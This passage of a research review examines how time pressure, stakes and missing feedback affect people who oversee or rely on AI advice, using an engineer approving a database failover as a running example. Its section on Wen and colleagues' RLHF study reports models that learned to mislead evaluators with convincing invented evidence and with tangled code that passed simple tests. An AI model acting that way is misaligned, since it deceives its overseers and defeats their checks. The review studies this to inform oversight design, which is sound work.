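An explanation therefore has to save her more time than it takes to read. A sentence naming the log that shows the backup's last health check might take three seconds to read and save a minute of searching, whereas a paragraph on why backups are usually reliable takes half a minute and saves no time. She may also skim it, as many of Spillner and colleagues' participants did even without a deadline.

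### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to act as doctors for sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, sometimes through an intermediate step. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins would also have worked, but they addressed fewer symptoms.

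Participants scored one point for the best medicine, half a point for a less effective one, and nothing for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 70%. It explained each recommendation by naming the intermediate symptom, which participants could check against the rules. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when it recommended a wrong or less effective medicine.

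Some participants saw the recommendation and explanation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer, which is one of the cognitive forcing designs described earlier. A mixed group randomly got one of these two formats or no advice on each puzzle, and a smaller group had no AI on any puzzle.

Two clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session, and the other showed a "recommended time" of 60 seconds for each alien, plus 20 seconds for revising an answer. The second clock turned orange at ten seconds and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers, and participants could still answer. Participants without clocks also had some reason to hurry, because everyone had to treat as many aliens as they could and the best performer in each group earned a $3 bonus.

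In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with clocks in every other block. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. But after people had worked against the clocks, they kept much of their added speed when the clocks were removed, apparently because they had learned to do the task quickly.

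Because of this carry-over, an experiment that gives the same person hurried and unhurried trials may underestimate the effect of time pressure. The carry-over may also matter in practice, since an engineer who has handled many urgent alerts might rush through a query that could have waited an hour.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with clocks throughout or without them.

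| | Average score, no clocks → clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

With clocks, overreliance among people who saw the advice first rose by 18 percentage points, and this time the increase was statistically significant. Overreliance was also higher in this group than among people who answered before seeing the advice. Average scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds of assistance, with or without clocks. People who saw the advice first were also the fastest, at 41 seconds on average. The recommended time was 60 seconds, so the countdown made them work faster than they needed to.

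The scoring helps explain how overreliance could rise so much while scores barely moved. The AI's advice was imperfect on 40% of puzzles, so an 18-percentage-point rise in overreliance means that people accepted about seven more imperfect recommendations per 100 puzzles. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations were for a medicine that still earned half a point. The same behaviour would have looked much worse if the second-best medicine had killed the patient.

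Some of these people may have checked the explanation and found nothing wrong. A second-best medicine followed from the rules, so a check would confirm it, and they would find a better one only by comparing the alternatives. The engineer could make the same mistake by verifying that the backup is healthy and approving the switch, when waiting two more minutes would have saved the orders. Under pressure, she may have time to confirm that switching would work, but not to consider whether waiting would work better.

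Swaroop and colleagues also found large differences between people. They split participants into a more and a less overreliant half and compared how each half used the different kinds of advice in the mixed group. On hard puzzles with clocks, the more overreliant half scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The less overreliant half scored about the same either way and was faster when the advice came first. This exploratory analysis suggests that requiring an initial answer helps some overseers but only slows others down.

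Without time pressure, people in the mixed group, who got advice first on only some puzzles, overrelied on it more than people who got it first on every puzzle. The difference disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

Every participant who had the AI's advice also had its explanation. The experiment therefore shows that pressure changes how people use explained advice, but not whether pressure changes the explanation's effect. Overreliance was higher under pressure, but it might have been at least as high without explanations.

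### Pathologists with ten seconds

Solving puzzles about aliens takes no training, and mistakes harm nobody. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 professionals who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image belonged to a tumour, a figure that laboratories use to decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. Each participant judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate, a display of the cells it had detected and example images to explain its reasoning. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

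The AI was a working system and made realistic mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half the images and far off on many of the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true figure, a threshold that one form of DNA sequencing requires.

In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert crossed the threshold to agree with it. This change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments. The share must be higher among answers that were right at first, because the 560 include cases in which the expert was initially wrong.

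This happened equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times out of 280 in each condition. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, with the experts' estimates off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. But with so few cases and so much variation among them, that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the 38 cases may also be ordinary inconsistency, since experts can give different answers to the same image two weeks apart, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

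There is firmer evidence that people relied more on the AI under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from their original estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which apparently analyses the same 560 assessments, found almost no change in the experts' confidence (3.65 against 3.63 on a five-point scale).

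On average, relying on the AI did no harm. Under the countdown, the experts' typical error grew from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. People with less time to form a judgement have good reason to give more weight to a second opinion that is usually sound. But this is dangerous when the opinion is wrong, and an average over all images hides those cases.

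### When pressure does not increase reliance

Other experiments have found that time pressure leaves reliance unchanged or even reduces it. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit worsened performance whether or not people had the aid, but when it came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only those working without the aid. Time pressure did not improve the overall result in either case, though it might have if it had made people follow a highly reliable aid more closely.

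In the later luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave one group 5 seconds to judge each bag and another group 10 seconds, both with an aid that was right 85% of the time. Among the 45 participants, accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5 seconds, and sensitivity to weapons fell from 2.81 to 1.96. The 5-second group didn't rely on the aid any more than the 10-second group did. That was probably a mistake, since the aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, higher than the 5-second group's.

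Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had for a first answer from the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI less when they had less time to weigh its suggestion. Limiting the time for the first answer had different effects in a spatial reasoning task and a counting task.

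In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then gave them unlimited time to decide whether the photographs showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after a two-second view and 14.8% after a ten-second view. Part of that increase arose because people made more mistakes after seeing the faces briefly and so disagreed with the system more often.

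People did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy dropped by 44% of its initial level after a two-second view and by 31% after a ten-second view. However, the system made only two errors at each viewing time, which is too few to show whether the difference is real.

| Experiment | What the researchers limited | When the advice came | Result of more pressure |
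|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Whole decision, by countdown only | Before the person's answer | Overreliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Whole decision | With the image, long after a first estimate | More movement towards the AI, no more right answers overturned |
| Hua and colleagues | Time to see the faces | After the person's answer | More changed answers, no clear rise in accepted errors |
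| Cao and colleagues | Time to weigh the advice | After the person's answer | People followed the AI less |
| Rieger and Manzey, first experiment | Time to inspect the bag | Before the inspection | Performance fell with or without the aid |
| Rieger and colleagues | Time to inspect the bag | Before the inspection | No greater dependence on the aid |

Most of these results fit the idea that people who are short of time stay close to where they started. Swaroop and colleagues draw on research into anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it with effort. Time pressure cuts that adjustment short. If people see the AI's advice first, they start from it, so pressure keeps them closer to it. If they have already answered, they start from their own view, and having too little time to consider the advice keeps them there. But having less time to form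 that view moves them closer to the advice, because they hold a weak first answer less firmly.

The luggage experiments don't fit so well. Participants saw the advice first, yet there was no sign that they relied on it more under time pressure. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found greater dependence because they set much tighter time limits. They add that their participants had little reason to depend on an aid that was less accurate than they were (88.3% of bags right working alone, 86.3% with the aid). The aid's quality does seem to matter. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an aid when pressed for time, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable. But Rieger and Manzey's experiments also included a highly reliable aid, so quality can't fully explain the different results.

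Another possible reason is that luggage screeners have the evidence in front of them. The aid shows a coloured signal when it detects a possible threat, but they can ignore the signal and search the picture themselves. The engineer has no picture to search and has not formed her own answer before seeing the advice, so she most resembles the people in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle study who saw the advice first. If the anchoring account is right, her deadline should make her more likely to approve.

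To give her a different starting point, the agent could send the facts first and hold back its recommendation until she has made a provisional choice. But the results from Cao and colleagues suggest that if she spends most of the four minutes on that choice, she may have too little time to take in good advice and may stick with a poor first guess.

The studies that found little or no effect of time pressure on accepted errors, by Rosbach and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, each gave the same people both hurried and unhurried trials. Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried behaviour persisted into unhurried trials under this design. If that also happened in these two studies, their comparisons would understate the effect of pressure.

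### Whether a deadline changes what an explanation adds

The findings above concern how much people rely on the AI. Fewer experiments test whether a deadline changes the benefit of an explanation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people assign unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. The researchers also varied the automation's transparency, meaning how much it revealed about the basis for its advice.

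People used the advice more accurately when the aid was more transparent, and less accurately when they had 12 seconds rather than 25. Greater transparency did not reduce the loss of accuracy caused by the shorter limit. If the benefit of transparency was similar at both limits, a designer who had tested the two displays only at 25 seconds would still have picked the right one for 12.

The effect of time pressure may depend on the form of the explanation. People can take in some displays at a glance, but written explanations take more time to read as they get longer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making (2024)* found that the effects of time limits and payment varied with the type of explanation, so a result for one type may not hold for another.

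### Three minutes to judge a persuasive answer

The shortest time limits in these experiments suit tasks that take seconds. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a task closer to the engineer's, with a few minutes to judge a written argument that they could not fully check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people approve of, usually by using a second model to predict human judgements. Wen and colleagues examined whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

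The study used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to choose between two answers, with the passage and the model's argument in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

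After the training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. People approved wrong answers much more often in all three versions of the experiment.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
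| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the questions with the first kind of training signal, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

The evaluators were still trying after the training, but the errors had become harder to find. The people judging answers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less, while the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try. An explanation can therefore pass the two or three checks the engineer has time for and still be wrong.

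The time limit probably contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to rely on the argument and look up parts of the text. The quotations a model chose could lead them to the wrong parts.

Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator a time limit, so their experiment isolates the effect of the training but not the effect of the limit. With an hour, people might have caught most of the extra errors, or the trained model's arguments might still have fooled them.

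Some details of the study bear on this but do not settle it. Groups of three to five people, working without time limits, produced the correct answers to the questions, so careful readers could find them. Those readers, however, pooled their judgements and saw no model-written arguments for the wrong answers. One of the training signals also imitated judgements that people had made without a time limit, yet the model trained on it still became much better at misleading the evaluators. Collecting unhurried judgements therefore did not prevent the problem, although the model may have exploited flaws in the imitation as well as those of the original judges.

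Comparing these evaluators with untimed judges in other projects would not isolate the effect of the time limit either. Wen and colleagues took their three-minute limit from Parrish and colleagues (2022), and other researchers have let people judge arguments without one. But a difference in accuracy between a timed and an untimed project could come from the questions, the arguments or the judges. To measure the deadline's effect, researchers would have to give the same arguments to similar people and assign the time limit at random. To learn whether the deadline changes the value of an explanation, they would also need a group at each limit that saw the answer without the argument.

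## High stakes

The stakes of a decision depend on who would lose what if the answer were wrong. The engineer at 02:40 could cost the shop thousands of dollars, leave customers without their orders and face hard questions from her manager in the morning. A participant in an online experiment might lose 80 cents. Researchers use "stakes" for both, and also for experiments in which nobody can lose anything.

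### Four kinds of stakes

The simplest way to raise the stakes is to give participants a scenario with serious consequences. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that people avoided algorithms more often when the described consequences were worse. In *When it really matters*, a laboratory experiment, people were also less willing to use an algorithm for particularly important decisions, even though it clearly outperformed a human expert. These participants could choose whether to use an algorithm, but the engineer cannot, because the agent's recommendation is already on her screen.

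With monetary stakes, participants face a real loss, but usually a small one. In the experiments below, participants could lose at most a bonus from the experimenter, so even the worst performer received some pay.

Responsibility means having to answer for the decision afterwards, and earlier findings on its effects are mixed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on automated aids and accepted fewer wrong recommendations. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, describe a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023) in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate use of AI advice. Both findings could be true, because the effect may depend on what the person has to answer for. An engineer who must show how she reached her decision has a reason to check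 the logs. If she expects blame only when things go wrong, she may prefer to approve, because she can then point to the agent's recommendation.

The fourth kind is harm to others, such as the shop's customers. None of the experiments in this section put anyone outside the study at risk, and an ethics board would probably not allow one that did.

### When to approve

How sure the engineer needs to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the recommended action is bad, L0 the loss from refusing a good action and L1 the loss from approving a bad one. Approving has an expected loss of p × L1, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L0. She should therefore approve only if

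p < L0 / (L0 + L1)

With losses of 10 and 90, the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. She should refuse an action that has a 15% chance of being bad, even though it is probably fine.

Plain accuracy doesn't account for this, because counting both mistakes equally puts the threshold at 50%. Suppose 100 requests arrive, each with a 20% chance of being bad, and the overseer can't tell which are bad. If she approves them all, she makes about 80 right decisions and loses 90 on each of the 20 or so bad requests, for a total of about 1,800. If she refuses them all, she makes about 20 right decisions and loses 10 on each of the 80 or so good requests, for a total of about 800. Approving everything is therefore four times as accurate but loses more than twice as much. A study of fraud analysts, discussed later, avoids this problem by scoring decisions in money.

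Equal penalties can also hide an explanation's effect. Suppose an explanation lowers the engineer's estimate of the danger from 12% to 8%. If her threshold for refusing is 10%, she switches from refusing to approving. But an experiment that rewards accuracy alone sets the threshold at 50%, so she approves either way, and researchers would conclude that the explanation had no effect on her decision. If the true danger was 12%, they would have missed a harmful explanation.

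The threshold depends on the ratio between the two losses, so larger losses do not in themselves call for more caution. If both losses grow a hundredfold, the threshold stays the same, although checking becomes more worthwhile on the effort-against-benefit account. A change in the ratio can move the threshold in either direction. Suppose an unnecessary switch to the backup costs the shop $1,800 in lost orders, while refusing a necessary one costs $6,000 in a longer outage. The engineer should then approve the switch unless she is more than about 77% confident (6,000/7,800) that the main database will recover. If the lost orders include payments that the shop can't trace, and an unnecessary switch costs $54,000, the threshold falls to 10%.

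### A larger bonus and a deadly disease

Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2026), which shares its main title with a separate study by Haduong and Smith, used both a serious story and money to raise the stakes. Participants looked at computer-generated "X-rays" of creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had an invented bone disease; a diagnosis required at least two symptoms. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images in a different order with an AI's diagnosis, which was wrong for 12 of them.

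| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on the screen |
| Bonus on offer | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Bonus starts to shrink below | 75% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
| Nothing left below | 60% accuracy | 75% accuracy |
| Participants analysed | 24 | 28 |

With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Johnson had instead predicted that higher stakes would make people more critical of the AI.

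The payment rules make this result more surprising, because the raised-stakes group had more reason to depart from the AI's advice yet followed more of its mistakes. A participant who copied every one of the AI's diagnoses would have been right 70% of the time, which would have kept part of the bonus in the low-stakes group but lost all of it in the raised-stakes group.

However, this evidence is fragile. The difference in overreliance was small to medium (r = 0.27), which is borderline significant with 52 people. Johnson also used the narrower count of overreliance. When the participant had been right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the raised-stakes group, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.054). Johnson reports the difference in decision time as significant, but a difference of 0.44 standard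 deviations ordinarily would not be in groups this small.

Johnson concludes that under raised stakes, people who deliberated longer deferred more to wrong advice. The statistical model suggests only that extra time stopped helping, not that it did harm. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds (× 3.09) that participants would stick to a right answer when the AI was wrong. Raising the stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32, which leaves an odds ratio of about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), meaning no effect.

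Johnson suggests this may be because the images were hard enough to make participants doubt their own judgement, so under pressure they left the decision to the AI. The engineer could react the same way.

The experiment raised the stakes by changing the story, the bonus and the accuracy target together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The story may have had little effect, since the median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups. The AI also gave its diagnoses without explanations, so the result applies only to reliance on unexplained advice.

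The bonus was also based on accuracy across the whole task, with no separate loss for each decision. Missing a deadly disease lowered a participant's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, the same as diagnosing disease in a healthy creature. The payment therefore kept the threshold for diagnosing disease at a 50% probability, even though the story made a missed disease sound fatal.

### Money at risk on hotel reviews

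Haduong and Smith asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer, without learning whether they were right. The researchers measured how often people adopted good advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a right first answer despite bad advice.

The analysis of the first experiment covered 85 people, 40 on fixed pay and 45 who could lose money for mistakes. The second group started with a $2 bonus for one set of eight reviews and lost 80 cents for each error. For another eight, they started with $1 and lost 10 cents for each error. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the study.

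On the 80-cent reviews, people with money at risk took good advice more often than people on fixed pay (p = 0.008) and resisted bad advice about as well. On the 10-cent reviews, they resisted bad advice less well than people on fixed pay (p = 0.013), perhaps because errors on those reviews seemed to matter less. The differences were tiny, and overall accuracy was 49% with money at risk and 48% on fixed pay.

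The loss was also smaller than it looked. Three errors used up the whole $2, so any further errors cost nothing, and participants who got about half of the eight reviews right would make about four errors. Losses from a real outage have no such cap, or at least a much higher one.

Haduong and Smith claimed in the paper's original subtitle that pressure "improves" AI-assisted decision making, but they later retitled the revised version *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. For this version, they recruited 302 people, who judged reviews for a 50-cent bonus, with an 80-cent loss for errors, or with a 30-second limit. The AI gave its verdict alone, with highlighted words that had influenced it, or with a short written rationale.

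The table shows how the two kinds of pressure changed the use of advice, compared with the same kind of explanation without pressure.

| Explanation | Loss for errors | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change in taking good advice, less resistance to bad advice | Little change in taking good advice, less resistance to bad advice |
| Highlighted words | More good advice taken, no change in resistance to bad advice | Less good advice taken, less resistance to bad advice |
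| Written rationale | Less good advice taken, less resistance to bad advice | Less good advice taken, less resistance to bad advice |

These patterns bear closely on whether pressure changes what an explanation adds. With money at risk, for instance, people made better use of highlighted words but worse use of the written rationale. However, Haduong and Smith did not test whether the effect of pressure differed between explanations, so some or all of this difference could be due to chance.

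In Haduong and Smith's statistical models, pressure was associated with weaker resistance to bad advice (p < 0.001) and slightly lower overall accuracy (p = 0.007). Participants also appeared to take good advice less often under pressure, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The models treat pressure as a single variable, so they can't separate the effect of the financial loss from that of the time limit. Haduong and Smith attribute most of the damage to the time limit and describe the effect of payment as minor.

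Participants hurried more than the time limit required, taking about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 when they had no limit. One participant wrote that they just went with the AI's decision in the timed cases. The reviews in the first experiment averaged 417 words, which takes about 1 minute 45 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the later reviews were as long, most participants were skimming even without a time limit.

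With money at risk and no time limit, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their performance barely changed. Reading the written rationales carefully may have helped little, because Haduong and Smith produced them by telling ChatGPT that a review was genuine or fake and asking it to explain why. Each rationale therefore supported the AI's verdict, right or wrong, and gave no information about how the AI had reached it.

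### When money helped

Other experiments have found that small payments improve the use of AI advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes confidently wrong. In an experiment with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket to a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

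Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with rewards and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%). Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the other group, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But the experiment didn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which the engineer may never get.

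Marcoccia and colleagues tested monetary incentives without giving participants feedback. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". Under these rules, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

With these payments, people asked for AI advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. But they still answered far too often. In the first of these experiments, people with AI access and money at stake got 17% of the questions right and said "I don't know" to only 2%, which implies an average loss of about 6 cents per question, when declining every question would have avoided any loss. They could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions on which the AI was usually wrong, but the people without AI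 lost only about 1 cent per question.

In two of the three experiments with payments, the payments made no difference to accuracy among people without AI (28% right without payments and 27% with them in one, 27% in both conditions in the other). They raised accuracy only among people who had the AI's advice, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. With money at stake, participants were more willing to go without the AI's answer or reject it, but they did not know more about the films.

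### A month's income for a right answer

All of these sums are small, and a common objection is that people would do much better if mistakes had serious consequences. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this without AI. The participants were 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large rewards. Each student answered two questions without a bonus and then two with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a right answer. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

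The questions measured well-known errors in reasoning. In one, students had to use the fact that a disease is rare when judging what a positive test means. In another, they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. A third measured whether an arbitrary number influenced their answers, an error called anchoring. A fourth used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think it costs 10.

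Students spent 39% longer on the questions when $130 was at stake than when $1.30 was. Their accuracy clearly improved only on the puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, from about 38% to 48%. Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points on the abstract versions of the disease and card questions. Their estimates were less precise for versions with a more familiar setting, where gains of up to 14 to 18 points were still possible. The arbitrary number influenced students' answers as much at high stakes as at low stakes.

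The results surprised experts too. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students with training in experimental economics to forecast them. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by a quarter from no bonus to the small bonus, and by another quarter from the small bonus to the large one.

Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems require the right way of looking at them, which people don't find just by trying harder. The bat-and-ball puzzle is different, because anyone who adds up the tempting answer can see it is wrong. This may also help explain why Shaw and Nave, who used puzzles of the same type, found such a large improvement.

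The engineer faces both kinds of problem. High stakes may prompt her to look up when the backup's last health check ran, but she would still not know how often a fault like this one clears by itself.

### Whether small sums can stand in for real losses

Small sums are easiest to justify when a researcher wants to know the direction of an effect. The prospect of losing 80 cents made people spend longer on their answers, and so did the prospect of gaining $130. A designer choosing between two explanations mainly needs to know which one works better, and could learn that from small payments even if real losses would change the size of the difference.

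Experiments with small stakes may not show even the direction of the effect that high stakes would have. In Enke and colleagues' study, students spent no longer on questions with a $1.30 bonus than on questions without one, so without the larger bonus the study would have found no effect of money on effort. The students always answered the questions without a bonus first, which makes this comparison less reliable than the one between the two bonuses. Enke and colleagues also cite research by Ariely and others (2009) on "choking", in which very large rewards can make people perform worse on tasks involving memory, creativity or motor skill. An explanation that helps a calm reader with 80 cents at risk could therefore overload a frightened reader with much more at risk.

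Small sums haven't had a consistent effect on reliance either. Wrong advice had more influence in Johnson's raised-stakes group but less in Marcoccia and colleagues' paid groups. This may be because Johnson's participants had to judge difficult images against a demanding target, while Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could decline to answer. An overseer who can refuse or ask for more time may react to high stakes differently from one who has to choose immediately.

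High stakes may change how willing people are to take a risk more than how well they reason. Enke and colleagues contrast their own results with research on gambles and bargaining, where higher stakes often change behaviour dramatically. When deciding whether to approve an agent's action, the engineer has to judge how likely the action is to be bad, which depends on her sensitivity, and decide how much danger to accept, which sets her criterion. If the two bodies of research carry over, a large potential loss will shift her criterion more than it improves her sensitivity. She might then refuse more requests, both good and bad, whichever explanation she sees. A study with small payments would underestimate that shift but could still fairly measure how well an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad.

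Researchers can reproduce the risk threshold of a high-stakes decision with small sums. If an overseer loses 1 cent for refusing a safe action and 9 cents for approving a harmful one, and cares only about the average loss, they should refuse any action with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. The threshold is the same for losses of $10,000 and $90,000. Johnson, Haduong and Smith, and Marcoccia and colleagues all made the two kinds of mistake equally expensive, so their experiments can't show whether an explanation helps people refuse an action that is probably safe but too dangerous to approve.

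## Decisions whose outcome is never learned

By morning the engineer knows that the shop came back online after she approved the switch, but not whether the main database would have recovered on its own, so she can't tell whether the agent's advice was right. If this happens every time, she could answer the agent's queries for years without learning how much to trust it.

### How feedback fails

Feedback is absent when nobody ever finds out which answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues give historical, interpersonal and political questions as examples. An experimenter can imitate this by withholding results until a study ends.

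People learn little from feedback that arrives long after a decision. Suppose the agent asks to delete some old backups, the engineer agrees, and eight months later somebody needs one. By then the engineer has forgotten what the agent wrote and why it convinced her.

With ambiguous feedback, people see a result but can't tell what caused it. If orders fall the day after the switch, customers may have left because of the lost data, or it may have been a slow day.

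With one-sided feedback, people learn the outcome only of the option they chose. The query at 02:40 is a variation on this.

| | Main database would have recovered soon | Main database would have stayed down |
|---|---|---|
| She approves the switch | Shop back, six minutes of orders lost | Shop back, six minutes of orders lost |
| She waits | Shop back, no orders lost | Outage drags on |

If she approves, she sees the same thing whether the advice was wrong (left column) or right (right column). She could find out which it was only by waiting. An engineer who approves every switch could therefore make dozens of needless ones without seeing a mistake.

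With other requests, she can make the opposite error, a wrong refusal, without finding out. If the agent asks to delete a directory and she agrees, a service may soon break and she will learn that she was wrong. If she refuses, she never learns whether the deletion would have been harmless. Someone who is too cautious about deletions will therefore stay that way, just as someone who is too ready to switch will go on switching.

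### How poor judgement earns a good record

People can gain confidence from outcomes that are weak evidence of how good their judgement is. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise a formal model they published in 1978. In their example, an employer sees how the people he hires turn out but not how the people he rejects would have done. In the model, the outcomes he sees depend on how good his judgement is, but also on how many applicants would succeed anyway, how many he hires, and how being hired affects their success.

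Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would do well in a job. A manager who picks ten at random will see about eight succeed, and will probably credit his eye for talent. If the firm's training raises the success rate of those he hires to 90%, he will see about nine succeed. He never learns that about 72 of the applicants he rejected would also have done well. Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could become and stay overconfident in poor judgement this way under a wide range of conditions.

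An overseer of a fairly reliable agent is in a similar position. If the agent is right 80% of the time, an engineer who approves every request without reading it will also be right 80% of the time. Even if she saw every outcome, that record would reflect the agent's skill, not hers. She may also watch the system closely after approving an action and fix small problems before they grow, so that a poor decision ends well.

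Einhorn and Hogarth also describe a waiter who believes he can spot generous customers. He gives them better service, they leave bigger tips, and the tips confirm his belief. He could test it by serving some of these customers badly and some of those he thinks are stingy well, but he would risk losing income.

The engineer could run the same test by occasionally refusing a switch that she thinks is right. With the losses assumed earlier, a needless switch costs the shop $1,800 and refusing a necessary one costs $6,000. If the advice is right 80% of the time, refusing loses $4,800 on average and approving loses $360. Each test would cost the shop an average of $4,440 more than approving the switch, and she would learn very little about the agent from one test.

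### When experience deserves trust

Experienced people often make good decisions in seconds without being able to say how. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when others should believe them. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, and they expected to disagree. They ended up agreeing on two conditions:

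1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen.
2. The person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns met both conditions. They could recognise babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and in one large study experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

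Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

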